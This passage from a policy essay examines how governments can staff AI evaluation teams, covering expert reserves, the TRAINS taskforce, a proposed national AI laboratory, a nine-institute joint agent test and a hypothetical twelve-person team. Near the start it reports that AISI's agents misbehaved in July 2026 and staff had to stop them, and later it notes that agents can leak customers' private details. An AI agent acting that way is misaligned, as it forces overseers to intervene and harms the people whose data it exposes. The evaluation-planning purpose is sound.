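Past experience is some reason to doubt that a reserve would work. During the Cold War, the US set up a reserve of business executives for national emergencies but never activated it. A 1983 government report found that it had few members, uneven training, very little money and vague assignments. The institute's plan for regular joint exercises addresses the training problem. An AI reserve should also give each member a specific job, such as reading agent transcripts or isolating a network.

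A reserve of outside experts also can't handle the first hours of an incident. When AISI's agents misbehaved in July 2026, its own staff had to stop them. Outside experts could have helped investigate afterward, but not decide whether to stop the agents.

### Laboratories, a taskforce and a proposed institute

Standing partnerships avoid some of this delay because the people already work for the government or a laboratory close to it. In November 2024 the US centre formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from:

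- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

Members lend expertise, equipment and other resources, and work together on new tests, risk assessments and red teaming. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory chose an applied research psychologist and the head of its generative AI investment as its representatives (PNNL, 2024).

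The taskforce gives a small centre access to knowledge it could not hire for, such as what makes a nuclear weapon difficult to build. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre's agreements with these three developers support testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across government take part through the taskforce.

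But the people on loan have other jobs. In a serious cyber crisis, the National Security Agency would want its specialists back just when the centre needed them most. The taskforce is therefore probably better for planned tests than for emergencies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a more permanent arrangement, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. Outside organisations run these centres, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, under long-term agreements with the government. The AI laboratory would develop tests, study security weaknesses in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. It could also pay more than the civil service.

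The federation suggests two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person including overheads. At the $350,000 that IFP estimates for a technical employee at CAISI, the same budget would pay for only about 370 people, so the freedom to pay more is useful only if Congress also provides the money.

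Similar centres recently took about 18 months to establish, so the laboratory would not help a government that needs evaluators this winter. Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The federation would give some of this oversight to an expanded CAISI, and suggests that CAISI and the laboratory exchange staff. Without that expansion, a few dozen overstretched people could have to supervise several hundred.

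### A joint test by nine institutes

National institutes can also pool their staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The US took part in the first two.

The July test brought together Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader and says that Australia contributed. The members pooled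 technical and language skills, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*. It is less clear how the other institutes divided the work.

The participants mainly studied how to test agents and treated the models' scores as secondary. In the fraud and leaks strand, they tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. If both agents worked in every language and both judges marked everything, that produced 36 sets of verdicts. Checking them takes people who can read each language well enough to notice when an agent's polite reply gives away a customer's private details, and few countries could staff that alone.

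The design also shows two ways the marking can affect a result. A judge model may understand one language better than another, so an agent might appear safer in Korean than in English only because the judge missed more of its mistakes in Korean. Human reviewers can catch this, but those who checked the transcripts could refer to the judges' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. For the next test, the institutes could hide the verdicts for a random share of the transcripts and see whether agreement falls.

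Joint tests are also slow. The full report appeared about six months after the first results. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, models' time horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. The delay matters little for lessons about marking, but it would make any capability scores a poor basis for a decision about a new model.

Taking part in such a test also doesn't make an institute able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records separately whether each institute helped design a test, whether it ran the models itself, and what access it had. An institute that only translates prompts would learn very little about running agents.

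### A country with twelve posts

Suppose a small country can pay for twelve people. The allocation below is an invented illustration, not any government's plan.

| Area | Posts | Skills with only one holder | What the team must borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | 3 | None | Extra engineers for a large cyber range |
| Elicitation and measurement | 2 | Elicitation; statistics | Designers of laboratory trials |
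| Cyber | 2 | None | Range builders; intelligence on real attackers |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | Biology | All chemistry; virology; a laboratory |
| Secure infrastructure | 1 | Secure infrastructure | Monitoring at night and at weekends |
| Foresight | 1 | Forecasting | Facilitators for scenario workshops |
| Law | 1 | Law | Court lawyers, if the country can fine developers |
| Briefing | 1 | Briefing | Nothing |

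The head of the team holds the briefing post and decides what to test. Five people do engineering, elicitation and measurement because tests for every risk need these skills. Cyber gets two posts because the team can do most of that work on its own computers. Biology gets only one because repeating the 2025 laboratory trial, which took four people more than a year, would occupy a third of the team. The biologist's main job is to judge other people's biology tests and find the right outside specialist.

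The law post is the easiest to give up. A country without enforcement powers could borrow a lawyer from a ministry when it negotiates access with a developer, and fill the post with a second elicitation researcher.

### If two people leave

If staff stay for four years on average, three of the twelve leave in a typical year, so losing two is ordinary. Seven of the team's nine skills have only one holder. Of the 66 pairs of people who could leave, 57 (86%) would take at least one skill with them, and 21 (32%) would take two.

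Cross-training reduces this risk a good deal. One engineer could learn elicitation and another could learn to run the secure systems. The statistician and the forecaster could learn each other's work, and the lawyer could learn to brief ministers. Only biology and law would then each depend on one person, and the team would lose a skill if both people left in 25 of the 66 possible pairs (38%). This assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave and that a cross-trained deputy can do the work well enough. In practice, the people whom AI companies want most will probably leave first, and a deputy will be slower than the specialist.

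It also matters which two leave. If they are the elicitation researcher and the statistician, and neither has a trained deputy, the other ten can still run tests and report that a model completed an attack. But they should stop telling ministers that a model's failure to complete one is reassuring, since nobody left can say whether a better setup would have changed the result. They should also stop ranking models with similar scores. A national statistics office or a hospital trials unit might lend a statistician. An elicitation researcher is much harder to find, and the team may have to ask a larger institute for a secondment.

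Losing the biologist and one cyber specialist would do less damage. The team could suspend its biology work, rely on partners' results for a while, and run fewer cyber tests. If the head and the forecaster left, the tests would continue, but the team could easily spend months repeating last year's tests because nobody would be choosing new ones.

### What a team can't outsource

A team can buy a cyber range, rent a laboratory and borrow a virologist, but it shouldn't let a contractor decide what to test. A company that sells cyber ranges will tend to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the government needs one. The right test also depends on what the minister can do with the result, which a contractor may not know and sometimes isn't allowed to know.

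The team must also be able to judge the contractor's work. For important contracted work, US policy already requires an agency to have staff who can evaluate what the contractor produces and come up with alternatives, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The agency must also oversee one contractor's assessment of another, so it still needs its own experts even if it hires a second company to check the first.

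A government team that can judge a contractor's work may still need the contractor, because judging work usually takes far less effort than doing it. Suppose a contractor delivers several hundred agent transcripts and has scored 20% of them wrongly. If the team rescores ten chosen at random, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 5% are wrong, rescoring ten gives a 40% chance. Two competent people could rescore the 45 or so needed for a 90% chance.

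However, rescoring can't show whether the contractor tried hard enough. A contractor that used a poor scaffold or a small token budget could mark every failed attempt correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the model can't do the task. To check this, someone on the team has to test the same model and try to get better results. This is why the twelve-person team needs its own elicitation researcher even if contractors run most of its tests.

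The team's own staff should also keep the authority to stop a dangerous test and the job of telling the minister what a result means. A contractor can help with both, but may be working for someone else when the minister calls back three months later.

### Whether small states should rely on partners

There is a good case against having the twelve posts at all. A model that can attack a company network in Britain can probably do so in Estonia or Uruguay. AISI has far more staff, gets models before release and publishes many of its results. A small country would duplicate some of this work, do it worse, and take security specialists away from its hospitals and banks. Developers also have little reason to give a dozen governments early access to a model when one or two are enough.

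I think this is mostly right about expensive tests of general abilities. A country with twelve evaluators shouldn't build its own version of AISI's hardened range or run its own trial in a biology laboratory.

It is less convincing about everything around those tests. Partners can stop sharing. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the US National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. A close ally might still see them privately, but other countries might not. Partners also choose questions that matter to them, and none has much reason to check whether a model's safeguards hold in Icelandic, or how an attack would work against another country's ageing hospital computers.

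A small team can do that work without anyone's permission by testing models that anyone can download or the public versions of others. It can also contribute its language and local knowledge to joint tests, which probably makes larger institutes more willing to share. Seconding one of its twelve members to a larger institute for six months would use about 4% of the team's annual working time, and that person would return with experience of testing models the team can't otherwise access.

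Even a government that relies entirely on partners needs staff who can assess their reports. They have to notice, for instance, that nobody was defending the network used in a test, or that ten attempts were too few to rank two models. If there were money for only three posts, I would hire an elicitation researcher, a statistician who can forecast, and someone with a security background to choose the questions and brief ministers. I would borrow all other expertise.
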